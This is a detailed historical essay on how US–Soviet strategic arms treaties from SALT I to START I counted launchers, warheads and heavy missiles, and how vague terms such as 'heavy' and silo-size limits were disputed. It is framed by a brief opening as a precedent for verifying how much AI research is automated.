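# Counting rules and definitional disputes in US–Soviet strategic arms treaties, and their use for measuring AI research automation

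## What the treaties had to count and what each side could see

In the last two decades of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their strategic nuclear weapons, the missiles and bombers with which each could strike the other's homeland. Neither government could open the other's missiles to see what was inside, so their negotiators agreed on counting rules, which fixed the number each weapon added to a treaty total regardless of what it actually carried. A future agreement on artificial intelligence between rival states could face the same difficulty if it depended on how much AI research AI systems already do, because that work happens inside laboratories that the rival cannot enter.

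The rules come from four agreements:

- May 1972, SALT I. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow, a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement took effect on 3 October.
- November 1974, Vladivostok. President Ford and Brezhnev settled the outline of a successor, with equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side.
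- June 1979, SALT II. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June. It never won ratification, because Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, and President Reagan gave up that policy in May 1986.
- July 1991, START I. The two governments concluded the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty on 31 July.

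### The weapons

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket launched from land that leaves the atmosphere and comes down on another continent. SALT II defined ICBMs as having ranges above 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the two mainlands by the northern route (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project). A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose but is launched from a tube in a submarine.

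A launcher is the silo (a reinforced shaft in the ground), submarine tube, or vehicle that fires a missile. It is separate from the missile and can outlast it. For example, the United States put its new Minuteman III missiles into silos it had built for older missiles, and the number of launchers stayed the same.

A warhead comes back through the atmosphere inside a reentry vehicle, and one missile may carry several of these vehicles. If each can go to its own target, they are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. An earlier design dropped a cluster of warheads around a single target, and American analysts counted each cluster as one weapon. A missile's throw-weight is the combined weight of its reentry vehicles, the devices that release and aim them, and the decoys and other aids that help them get past defences.

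Heavy bombers are aircraft that a treaty treats as intercontinental. SALT II named the existing ones: the B-52 and B-1 on the American side, and the Tupolev-95 ("Bear") and Myasishchev ("Bison") on the Soviet side. A bomber can carry bombs, short-range missiles or cruise missiles. A cruise missile flies on wings for most of its journey, like a small pilotless aircraft. An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) lets the bomber stay far from its target.

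### Two unlike forces

The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs. It kept a large bomber fleet, with 576 aircraft in 1969 according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). The Soviet Union kept building, and its ICBM force rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I talks, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. A declassified American intelligence estimate in the online archive The Black Vault puts the Soviet force on 1 October 1972 at about 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 SLBM launchers and 195 heavy bombers, including tankers.

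The missiles differed in kind as well as in number. American designers had moved from the big Titan II to the smaller, cheaper and more accurate Minuteman. Soviet designers produced a rough counterpart to Minuteman, the SS-11, but also the much larger SS-9. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) lists three possible reasons for the SS-9: to make up for poor accuracy, to offset the Titan II, or to threaten American silos. The agency could observe the missile but admitted that it did not know which reason was right.

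The United States responded to Soviet numbers with the MIRV. Its first missiles with MIRVs, the land-based Minuteman III and the sea-based Poseidon, entered service in 1970. The first Soviet ones followed in 1974–75.

Because the two sides' forces were so different, the choice of unit largely determined who was ahead. The 656 American submarine missiles were spread across 41 submarines, 16 to each. The CIA assumed ten reentry vehicles on each Poseidon missile, so a Poseidon submarine adds 16 to a count of launchers and about 160 to a count of warheads. For bombers, the agency assumed that a late-model B-52 carried four bombs and six short-range missiles, weighing 10,272 kilograms in all, and that a Bear could carry a single air-to-surface missile of 11,364 kilograms. The Bear is therefore slightly ahead by weight, while the B-52 leads ten to one by number of weapons.

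The CIA compared the two forces by several such units. Its results for 1976 were as follows.

| Unit | Side ahead |
|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers) | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight plus bomber payload | Roughly level |
| Equivalent megatonnage (explosive power, marked down for very large warheads) | Soviet Union |
| Reentry vehicles on missiles | United States |
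| Reentry vehicles plus bomber weapons | United States |
| K factor (missiles' power to destroy hardened targets) | United States |

The K factor shows how much the comparison between the two sides depended on the formula. In its basic form, it is the warhead's yield raised to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance quadruples the score, while getting the same increase from yield alone requires eight times the yield. The formula therefore gives much more weight to accuracy, where the United States was strong, than to yield, where the Soviet Union was strong.

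Each of these units has a valid use. A planner who wants to know how many targets a force can attack needs the number of weapons. Throw-weight is more useful for judging how many warheads the other side could add in future, which worried some Western observers because smaller warheads and guidance systems would let big missiles carry more warheads. But negotiators had to choose what to count, and officials knew which choices would benefit their side. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary in the mid-1970s, thought the talks must correct the American disadvantage in throw-weight, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) gives a similar account of the American debate in those years. The United States kept its lead in total warheads, while arguments about a dangerous Soviet advantage rested on other measures,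 including throw-weight.

The two sides also disagreed about whose weapons to count, and which ones. Moscow wanted British and French missile submarines counted against the American total, and in the SALT II talks it proposed including American aircraft and missiles based near Soviet territory. Washington, which had allies overseas to defend, resisted. The 1972 estimate included 120 Soviet SS-11 launchers that may have had European targets, though their missiles could reach the United States.

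### What satellites and listening posts could show

Neither government would let the other's inspectors in during the 1970s. The SALT agreements relied on each state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which they called national technical means of verification. Article V of the Interim Agreement required each side to use them, forbade interference with the other side's, and banned deliberate concealment that would impede them. The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that the same provision in the missile-defence treaty prohibited, for example, interfering with a satellite in orbit. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change how it already built, assembled or overhauled its weapons.

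Large fixed objects were easy to count. The American figure of about 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers in May 1972 included silos still under construction. Submarines could also be counted, but the American delegation was uneasy enough about covered shipyards to state on the record that the concealment rule applied to the fitting-out and berthing of submarines. Photographs can show the outward features of aircraft. Mobile missiles were harder to count, so the United States wanted to ban land-mobile ICBMs.

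Each side could also learn about the other's missiles by listening to telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a flight test. According to the official American history of SALT II, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, monitoring tests was an important part of verification because some characteristics of a weapon become apparent only during testing.

Neither side could see what the other's individual missiles and bombers carried. Time's *SALT a Season for Reason*, written in 1969 as the United States was testing its first MIRVs, pointed out that spy satellites could not show whether a missile in a concrete silo had them. A flight test may show that a type of missile can release several reentry vehicles, but not how many a particular missile carries in its silo years later. Bombers pose the same problem, and ground crews can also change their loads during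 routine work. Even the CIA's tables used assumed loads for both American and Soviet missiles and bombers.

Declarations filled some of the gap. On the day SALT II was signed, the Soviet delegation handed over its own totals, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) also reproduces: 1,398 ICBM launchers, 608 of them for missiles with MIRVs, 950 SLBM launchers, and 156 heavy bombers. The declaration gave no total for warheads. The United States wanted these figures so that both sides would apply the categories in the same way, and did not rely on them for verification. The two governments could take doubtful cases to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where one could raise what its satellites had seen and the other could offer an explanation. START I later added inspections and an exchange of test data.

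### Which words bound both sides

Many of the rules were in statements attached to the treaties, and these statements came in several grades. The National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* contains the full set for SALT I.

An article is part of the main text and binds both parties once the agreement is in force. An agreed statement is a supplementary text that both delegations accepted. The two heads of delegation initialled these statements in 1972, and one of the statements defined an ICBM, which the articles did not. A common understanding in SALT I was less formal. One side made a statement and the other said it agreed. In May 1972, for example, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov proposed that both sides observe the agreements from the date of signature. The Americans accepted in principle and said what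 they understood this to mean, and the Soviet delegation agreed with their interpretation.

A unilateral statement is one the other side has not agreed to. Semenov declared on 17 May 1972 that if America's NATO allies enlarged their fleets of modern missile submarines, the Soviet Union could enlarge its own to match. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected the claim a week later, and both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. The American definition of a "heavy" missile was also a unilateral statement, which Washington made because Moscow would not agree to a definition.

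Articles, agreed statements and common understandings expressed commitments by both sides, and unilateral statements did not. The White House text of 1972, in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), likewise groups initialled statements and common understandings under "agreed interpretations" and lists unilateral statements separately. In SALT II, both governments committed to the agreed statements and common understandings in their own names. SALT II as a whole was less binding than its wording suggests, because it never entered into force. International law obliged each signatory only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until that signatory made clear that it would not become a party.

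START I changed the labels somewhat. According to the American government's commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* (available from the Federation of American Scientists), agreed statements have the same legal standing as the rest of the treaty. "Joint statements" are authoritative interpretations but not part of it. Other declarations, including one on the Soviet Backfire bomber, were "politically binding". If a state broke one, it could expect a political response, but the other side had no right to enforce the promise under international law.

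### Three tests for a counting rule

Can the rival check the rule? How far is its number from the truth? And whom does the error favour?

A launcher count was easy to check for the Poseidon submarine, because Soviet intelligence could identify the boat and count its 16 tubes. But it understated the boat's warheads by about 144, if the CIA's assumed load is right. In 1972 this error favoured the United States, the only side with MIRVs in service. The advantage was temporary, because once the Soviet Union had MIRVs of its own, a rule that ignored warheads also favoured the Soviet side, whose larger missiles had room for more of them.

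According to the official history of SALT II, the treaty's counting rules were there specifically for verification. That is a good reason to count by type, but the number of warheads assigned to each type has to be chosen on other grounds. Suppose one treaty had counted every Poseidon missile as one warhead and another had counted it as ten. Soviet analysts could have checked either total the same way, by counting tubes and multiplying.

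## SALT I counts launchers and leaves "heavy missile" undefined, 1972–1979

The Interim Agreement froze launchers at about the numbers the two sides already had. Article I, as printed in *SALT I Text*, barred both governments from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and an agreed statement let them finish the silos already under construction. This left the United States with 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,618, though Article I doesn't state any totals.

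A freeze was easier to negotiate than equal ceilings, which would have required the two sides to agree on how many Minutemen were equivalent to one Soviet SS-9. To verify a ban on new silos, each side only had to recognise a new silo in a photograph. The Aerospace Corporation calls the agreement a holding action, meant to allow time for a fuller one. According to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the higher Soviet launcher total offset American leads in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy, none of which the agreement limited.

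A protocol set explicit limits for submarines, allowing the United States up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 tubes on 62. Once the Soviet Union passed a baseline of 740 tubes, it had to retire one older launcher for each additional tube.

Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, explained to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, how the baseline of 740 was derived. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 of its newest submarines built or under construction, with 608 to 652 tubes. Another 100 tubes on older boats brought the range to 708–752. Smith called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" near the top of that range. It also nearly matched a second calculation, since the Soviet Union had 209 old ICBM launchers to trade in, and 950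 minus 209 is 741.

The two sides then argued about which boats the 740 included. In Moscow on 25 May, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger wanted to include the diesel-powered boats that the Americans called the G class. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied that these had never been part of the count. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, agreed to count the older nuclear-powered boats, the H class. Kissinger proposed leaving out the diesel boats unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on them, and the protocol contains a rule to that effect. So although satellites could check the number of tubes, the two sides still had to negotiate which tubes to count.

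### More warheads in the same silos

Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. According to a 1973 American assessment circulated in NATO, the agreement's only significant limit on the quality of missiles or launchers was on the size of ICBM silos. Either government could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with one that carried several warheads without adding to its treaty total.

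In a June 1979 declaration, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union listed 1,398 ICBM launchers. That was about 14 percent fewer than in 1972, mainly because the Soviet Union had traded in old launchers for submarine tubes, but 608 of the 1,398 were now for missiles with MIRVs.

SALT II makes it possible to work out an upper limit on the warheads these missiles carried. The treaty text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), lists the largest number of reentry vehicles that each type of missile had released in tests. For the three Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs, the numbers were four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9. Suppose that all 313 launchers for the largest missiles held SS-18s with ten warheads, that the other 295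 launchers for MIRVs held SS-19s with six, and that the remaining 790 missiles carried one each:

313 × 10 + 295 × 6 + 790 × 1 = 5,690

The true number was lower, because some of the 295 were SS-17s and not every SS-18 carried ten. Still, the upper limit on the number of warheads the Soviet ICBM force could carry had risen about three and a half times while its launcher count fell.

General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and opposed SALT II, later estimated that the Soviets had about 6,000 ICBM warheads and the Americans 2,000. His estimate is plausible because he was describing the period around the end of the Carter administration, when Soviet deployment had gone further. The American figure is also about double the number of American ICBM launchers. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he argued that the negotiators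 had limited the wrong thing, because "launchers don't kill" and warheads do.

His comparison covers only land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest, and leaves out American submarines, whose Poseidon missiles put the United States ahead in total warheads. Part of the gap on land also resulted from an American decision. The United States had tested Minuteman III with as many as seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and in SALT II it agreed not to exceed three.

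The Soviet leadership also complained about counting launchers. During the 1972 summit, Brezhnev told Nixon he had read in the *Washington Post* that the United States planned ten large new submarines with 24 missiles each. Kissinger answered that the ceiling would still apply, since the Americans would retire three Polaris boats for every two new ones. Both groups have 48 tubes in total. Brezhnev objected that the United States would "make a leap forward in range and capacity", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Nixon replied that none of the new boats would be in service before the five-year agreement ended.

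The most serious criticism of the freeze is that it did not limit MIRVs, which give both sides more to gain by firing first in a crisis. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each silo it destroys, but a missile with ten warheads can threaten several silos. On the assumptions above, 313 heavy missiles could carry 3,130 warheads, almost three for each of the 1,054 American silos. The OSD Historical Office describes this as a central critique of both SALT agreements, which left MIRVs free to make the arms race worse. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* also notes that SALT I did not constrain MIRVs and that SALT II limited them only moderately.

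Defenders of the freeze could point out that the Soviet Union had been adding silos quickly and then stopped, and they could question how much the extra warheads mattered. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs judged a successful strike on the Minuteman force "extremely difficult, if not impossible", given the accuracy and reliability of the SS-9. The Air Force thought officials had greatly exaggerated the danger, and National Security Council staff expected American submarines to deter an attack even if the silos became vulnerable. The first two judgments rested on the Soviet missiles of 1972, so they are weak evidence about the more accurate ones that followed, but the argument about submarines did not depend on Soviet accuracy.

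In the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the summit, Kissinger's White House office anticipated opponents' criticism that the agreements did nothing about future offensive threats.

### Negotiating over "heavy"

Article II of the agreement was meant to restrain the largest missiles. It barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern "heavy" ones. The United States aimed this rule at the Soviet SS-9. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, written before the summit, projected that the Soviet Union would have 313 of these missiles and would be unable to adapt other silos for more.

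The article did not define the threshold for a heavy missile. Nobody doubted that the SS-9 was heavy and the SS-11 light, but a new missile between the two would be hard to classify.

American negotiators had proposed a dividing line between light and heavy missiles based on volume. Two papers by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, give different values for it. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gives 70 cubic metres, just above the SS-11's 69, while *SALT I Revisited* (1979) gives 79. According to Smith's account to the Senate, which the second paper cites, the Soviet delegation replied that no number was necessary because both sides knew what "light" and "heavy" meant.

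The definition of a heavy missile was still unsettled a week before the signing. Kissinger (1972) told Smith on 19 May that the Soviet leadership had listed it among the remaining obstacles and complained that the American delegation was too slow. A few days later, Smith reported that the delegation was still pressing for an agreed definition but thought the Soviet side unlikely to accept one. He suggested that the two sides might agree on a statement about silo dimensions and the United States might make its own statement about heavy missiles, which is what happened.

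Before then, Nixon and Brezhnev came close to a stronger commitment. Nixon wanted to say publicly that modernisation would not significantly increase missile size, and to define "significantly" as 15 percent. Otherwise, he said, a critic in the Senate could claim that the agreement allowed the Soviet Union to double the size of its missiles. Brezhnev preferred a mutual commitment, saying that a unilateral statement would look like one agreement in Moscow and another in Washington. He summed up by saying that both sides expected no significant increase in the size of "silos and missiles". They discussed 10 and 15 percent, and Brezhnev said he would consult his colleagues about the exact figure.

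By the afternoon of 25 May, the text under discussion no longer covered missiles, only silos. Kissinger accepted a Soviet version under which silo size would not increase at all. Gromyko then offered, as a concession, to change this to "not be substantially increased". Kissinger complained that Gromyko was withdrawing from an agreed position and asked for a figure of 10–15 percent. When they met again late that night, Smirnov thought such precision out of place in so large a document and asked what they would do about an increase of 15½ percent.

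During the same session, Kissinger remarked that the Americans "have not insisted on the volume limitation", although the two sides had discussed it. The bracketed explanation in the record confirms that the remaining limit was on silo dimensions. The meeting ended after midnight without agreement.

The next day the two governments signed a three-part package. An agreed statement said that modernisation would not significantly increase the dimensions of ICBM silos. In a common understanding, Smith said this meant an increase of no more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions", and Semenov replied that the Soviet side agreed. In a unilateral statement, Smith regretted that the Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition of a heavy missile, and said the United States would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then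 in service on either side.

This last statement used "significantly" for missiles without giving a percentage, although the Americans had insisted on one for silos because the word was too vague. Smith had cabled the wording on 23 May, before the percentage for silos was settled, and he read it out three days later with no change in substance.

### How much larger a silo could become

The 10–15 percent figure applied to the silo's dimensions, but the silo's volume mattered more for the missile inside. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter. Increasing the diameter therefore adds much more volume than increasing the depth by the same percentage.

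| Dimension increased | Volume added by a 10% increase | Volume added by a 15% increase |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10% | 15% |
| Diameter only | 21% | 32% |
| Both | 33% | 52% |

A 15 percent increase in diameter, for instance, multiplies the volume by 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3225. If the depth also grows by 15 percent, the volume increases by a factor of 1.3225 × 1.15, or about 1.52.

The words of 1972 did not settle which row applied. Paul Nitze, a member of the American negotiating team, told a Senate committee that year that the background to the talks made the answer clear. In his view the allowance was for one dimension, or possibly for a combination of the two, and did not let a builder take the full 15 percent in both. That would make 32 percent the largest possible increase in volume. The Heritage Foundation, which quotes him, was less confident that the text ruled out 52 percent. (Its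 paper also gives nearly 30 percent for an increase in either length or diameter alone, which is right only for diameter.)

SALT II expressed the limit in terms of volume. Article IV allowed each side to increase a silo's original internal volume by no more than 32 percent, by widening it, deepening it or both. The baseline was the silo's volume on 26 May 1972, when SALT I was signed, or on the day it became operational if that was later. Fixing the baseline prevented either side from enlarging the same silo by 32 percent repeatedly.

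It is a good inference from the arithmetic that the number came from squaring 1.15. The fit is very close, the shared baseline date suggests that the drafters were building on the earlier rule, and Nitze's interpretation leads to the same figure. But the treaty text gives no derivation, neither side converted the percentages into volumes in the Moscow talks of May 1972, and no statement from the negotiators confirms the link.

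SALT II was also looser than SALT I on depth. A builder who used the whole allowance on depth could make the silo 32 percent deeper, more than twice what SALT I had allowed. Using it all on diameter would make the silo 14.9 percent wider, practically the same as before. The new rule excluded the 52 percent increase in volume that the most generous interpretation of the old rule allowed, but it gave designers more freedom to choose a longer missile.

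### The SS-19

In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing some of its SS-11s with a new missile, the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation paper of 1978 puts the SS-11 at 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 at about 100, which is about 45 percent larger. The institute's 1979 paper says the new missile was more than 60 percent larger. Even the lower estimate is well above both versions of the heavy-missile threshold the Americans had proposed in 1972. The SS-19 could also carry six independently targetable warheads, so each replacement could add about five warheads without changing the launcher count.

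A limit on silo size did not reliably limit missile size, because a missile does not fill its silo and a designer can use more of the space around it. If a silo's diameter grew by 15 percent, its volume would grow by 32 percent, and a missile 45 percent larger would fill a share of the silo only about a tenth larger than before. These figures are illustrative, because the sources do not give the silo measurements. The defence analyst Colin Gray pointed to another way to fit a larger missile, the "cold launch", in which compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine fires, so the silo needs less room for exhaust, although the SS-19 did not use this method.

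According to the 1978 paper, American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos by more than 10–15 percent. Any case against the SS-19 therefore rested on the claim that it was a heavy missile in a launcher for light ones, which Article II prohibited.

The critics argued that the Soviet Union had defeated the purpose of the rule. Article II was meant to keep large missiles out of silos built for small ones, and the Americans had said before the signing what they meant by large. Kissinger told reporters in June 1972 that verifiable provisions, above all the limit on silos, reinforced the ban on conversion. He also warned that legalistic readings of numbers "about which we have left absolutely no doubt" would threaten the whole new relationship with Moscow. The Heritage Foundation also claims that American negotiators believed at the signing that both sides accepted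 their general definition.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the record. The American statement began by regretting the lack of a common definition, and Smith had predicted the Soviet refusal days earlier. The critics have better support in Brezhnev's conversation with Nixon, where he spoke of limiting missiles as well as silos. On its own, that remark would have required him to explain the SS-19. But he had left the percentage open, and the agreement he signed about three days later mentioned only silos. Kissinger knew the difference between limiting silos and limiting missiles, because he had told Smirnov and Gromyko that he was not insisting on a limit on volume.

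It is less clear what the negotiators knew about the SS-19 itself. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, an estimate from late 1972, reported new Soviet silos in two basic sizes, large and small, and forecast a phase of qualitative improvements. That October, according to the OSD Historical Office, a CIA representative told officials that a large new missile had been confirmed. But this was the expected replacement for the SS-9, and both reports came after the signing. The evidence from May 1972 shows that the Americans knew the agreement did not settle the question of missile volume, but not that they knew which missile would benefit.

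Moscow had maintained throughout SALT I that an agreed definition of a heavy missile was not essential, and it had made clear that it did not accept the American one. It therefore answered the charge by arguing that the unilateral statement did not bind it and that it had kept to the silo rule it had accepted.

The American government came to the same legal conclusion. In a February 1978 report on Soviet compliance to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quoted in the 1978 Heritage Foundation paper, it said that the SS-19's size was "not a violation of the Interim Agreement provisions". It explained that it had raised the missile with the Soviet Union in early 1975 to show how much importance it attached to the distinction between light and heavy missiles in the SALT II talks. Gray, whose article on the affair asked whether the Soviets had been cheating, agreed, writing that the Soviet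 Union had violated only a unilateral American understanding.

At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979, Ambassador Robert Buchheim, who represented the United States on the Standing Consultative Commission, said the statement had been unilateral "because we could not get agreement" and that such statements did not bind the Soviet Union. Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on arms control for about twelve years, told the senators that this one "clearly had no effect". Neither man thought such statements were always useless. Buchheim had noticed that Soviet officials, when defending themselves against an American complaint, sometimes described their conduct in terms that fitted an American statement without referring to it. Graybeal also warned against treating silence as consent.

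The critics' complaint and the official finding can both be right, because the Soviet Union complied with a text that did not achieve what the Nixon administration had told Congress and the press it would. Those assurances were the more avoidable fault, since Kissinger presented the limit on silos as a safeguard a few weeks after agreeing to leave missile volume out of it.

### From volume to weight

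The definition of "heavy missile" remained unsettled for several more years. A Ford administration draft position, held at the Ford Library, still listed it among the issues to negotiate before signing. By February 1978 the two delegations had agreed in their draft text to define the term by weight.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, defines a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or a greater throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the date of signature. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Because exceeding either limit makes a missile heavy, a designer could not escape the rule by making a compact missile with an unusually large payload.

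Weight was also a closer guide than volume to throw-weight, which was what worried the Americans. Volume is only a loose guide because throw-weight depends partly on the missile's fuel and shape. But the change made verification harder, because analysts can estimate the size of a missile or its silo from photographs but need flight-test data to estimate its weight.

The definition works only if both sides know which existing missiles are light. In its SALT II glossary, the US government described the SS-19 as the heaviest of these. A missile that the United States would have called heavy under its 1972 statement thus became the upper limit of the light class. To critics, this looked like a reward for ignoring the American position. Defenders could say that the SS-19 was already in its silos by 1979, and that a definition excluding it would have required the Soviet Union to remove a large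 part of its newest force. The Soviet government was unlikely to agree to that to satisfy a statement it had rejected.

The higher line also benefited the United States. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, with up to ten reentry vehicles. Because the boundary between light and heavy was set at the SS-19, that missile could be much larger than Minuteman. The Carter administration wanted to build such a missile, the MX, and said the treaty would permit it.

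The agreed text contained no weights in kilograms. Senator John Glenn said at the 1979 hearing that the Soviet Union had not agreed to a definition of the limit set by the SS-19. Graybeal confirmed that the figures the United States planned to use to separate light missiles from heavy ones were again a unilateral American statement. He thought they would help in any later dispute, because Washington could show that it had announced in advance how it would behave. But the figures would not settle what the SS-19 weighed. The two sides had agreed that this missile marked the boundary, which was much more than they had agreed on in 1972, but each still had its own figure for its weight.

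### Who could have heavy missiles

SALT II also prohibited new fixed ICBM launchers and repeated the ban on converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. It barred any ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the SS-18, the heaviest already deployed. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its launchers for modern heavy missiles, by then usually put at 308, while the United States, which had none, could not build any. The American Titan II was large, but it belonged to the older generation, and the treaty barred converting its silos for modern heavy missiles.

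Rowny listed this first among the concessions he thought the Carter administration should not have made, calling it a "unilateral advantage". He attributed the Soviet lead in ICBM warheads (three to one) and throw-weight (about three and a half to one) to the Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles. The monopoly explains only part of the warhead lead. With ten warheads each, 308 SS-18s would carry 3,080, about half of his total for Soviet ICBMs. Much of the rest was on the SS-19 and SS-17, which counted as light missiles.

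The Pentagon had tried to change this during the SALT II talks. In 1972 American officials considered capping throw-weight at the Soviet level, the American level, or something in between. A cap at the Soviet level would have been easy to negotiate but, in Kissinger's view, of doubtful strategic value. A cap at the American level would have required the Soviet Union to give up both the SS-9 and its replacement. Over the following years the United States kept asking for cuts in the heavy force, and the Soviet Union kept refusing. According to the Heritage Foundation, the United States eventually dropped the request.

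The case for accepting the imbalance depends on what the Soviet Union gave up. It had agreed, with some reluctance, to leave American aircraft and missiles based near its territory out of the Interim Agreement. Smirnov told Kissinger in 1972 that geography and these forward bases gave the United States "a very big advantage", and that Soviet naval officers considered their own permitted numbers extremely small. American designers had also turned away from very large missiles before any treaty stopped them, so the ban ruled out a weapon the United States had not chosen to build. Rowny would reply that an option has value even to a government that is not using it. That is fair, although the MX would have let the United States put ten warheads on one missile without needing a heavy one.

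START I finally made cuts and defined a heavy missile by weight. Its definitions annex classes an ICBM type as heavy if any missile of that type has a launch-weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. The SS-19 did not exceed either threshold. The treaty limited each side to 154 deployed heavy ICBMs, half the Soviet force of 308, and to 1,540 warheads on them, or ten per missile. It also banned new types of heavy ICBM. The two governments could set the thresholds in kilograms because by 1991 they were exchanging data on the launch-weight and throw-weight of their own missiles.

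## How SALT II counted multiple-warhead missiles and cruise-missile bombers, 1974–1979

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but did not limit warheads, partly because of what each side could monitor, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Ford and Brezhnev came closer to limiting warheads at Vladivostok in November 1974, when they agreed that each side could have no more than 1,320 systems with MIRVs within a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* summarises the written understanding.

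The new ceiling was harder to apply than the old one, because satellites could not show which silos held missiles with MIRVs.

A year after Vladivostok, the two delegations still disagreed about what the 1,320 limit would count. Their joint draft of 13 November 1975, attached to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, includes both versions. The Soviet version counted launchers containing missiles with MIRVs, so whether a launcher counted depended on what was inside it. The American version treated a missile as MIRVed if its type had flown with MIRVs at least once. On instructions from Moscow, the Soviet delegation rejected the American paragraph, along with a protocol on MIRV verification.

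The Soviet version was more accurate. If both governments had applied it honestly, the total would have equaled the real number of launchers holding missiles with MIRVs. But neither could have checked the other's total. SALT II adopted the American approach.

### The ceilings

The treaty of 1979 set its limits one inside another:

- 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-to-surface ballistic missiles (rockets that an aircraft carries and releases), falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981
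- 1,320 launchers of missiles with MIRVs and heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres
- 1,200 launchers of missiles with MIRVs
- 820 launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs

Air-to-surface ballistic missiles with MIRVs would also have counted under the 1,320 and 1,200 ceilings, but neither side had any. The Federation of American Scientists' online treaty text misprints the 1,320 ceiling as "1,320,455", which would exceed the overall limit of 2,400.

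Each side could choose its own mix within these limits. A side that used its full allowance of 2,250 might have 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, 380 launchers for MIRVed submarine missiles, 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and 930 single-warhead missile launchers and other bombers.

The ceiling of 1,200 came from bargaining and had little to do with verification. President Carter proposed it to Gromyko on 23 September 1977. At the same meeting, Gromyko read out a message from Brezhnev saying that the two sides must settle the issue "not arithmetically but politically". Four days later Gromyko offered 1,250, but the treaty used Carter's number. According to the American record of the second meeting, published by the Office of the Historian, Carter explained that the 120 places between 1,200 and 1,320 could go to bombers with cruise missiles. He regarded them as a balance for the 308 Soviet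 heavy missiles and said he would have preferred a ceiling of 1,100.

### Counting by type

SALT II decided which launchers counted as MIRV launchers in two steps, starting with the missile. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. The treaty named the existing types: Minuteman III, Poseidon and Trident C-4 on the American side, and the SS-17, SS-18, SS-19 and submarine-launched SS-N-18 on the Soviet side.

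The second step counted launchers by type. If a type had been developed and tested for firing a MIRV missile, every launcher of that type counted toward the MIRV ceilings, except those used only for testing and training. If one launcher held or fired a MIRV missile, all launchers of its type counted too. Read literally, this meant that one SS-19 in a silo built for the SS-11 would add every silo of that design to the count.

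An analyst could apply both steps without knowing what any particular silo contained. The first step required observing flight tests, and the second required photographs good enough to tell one silo design from another.

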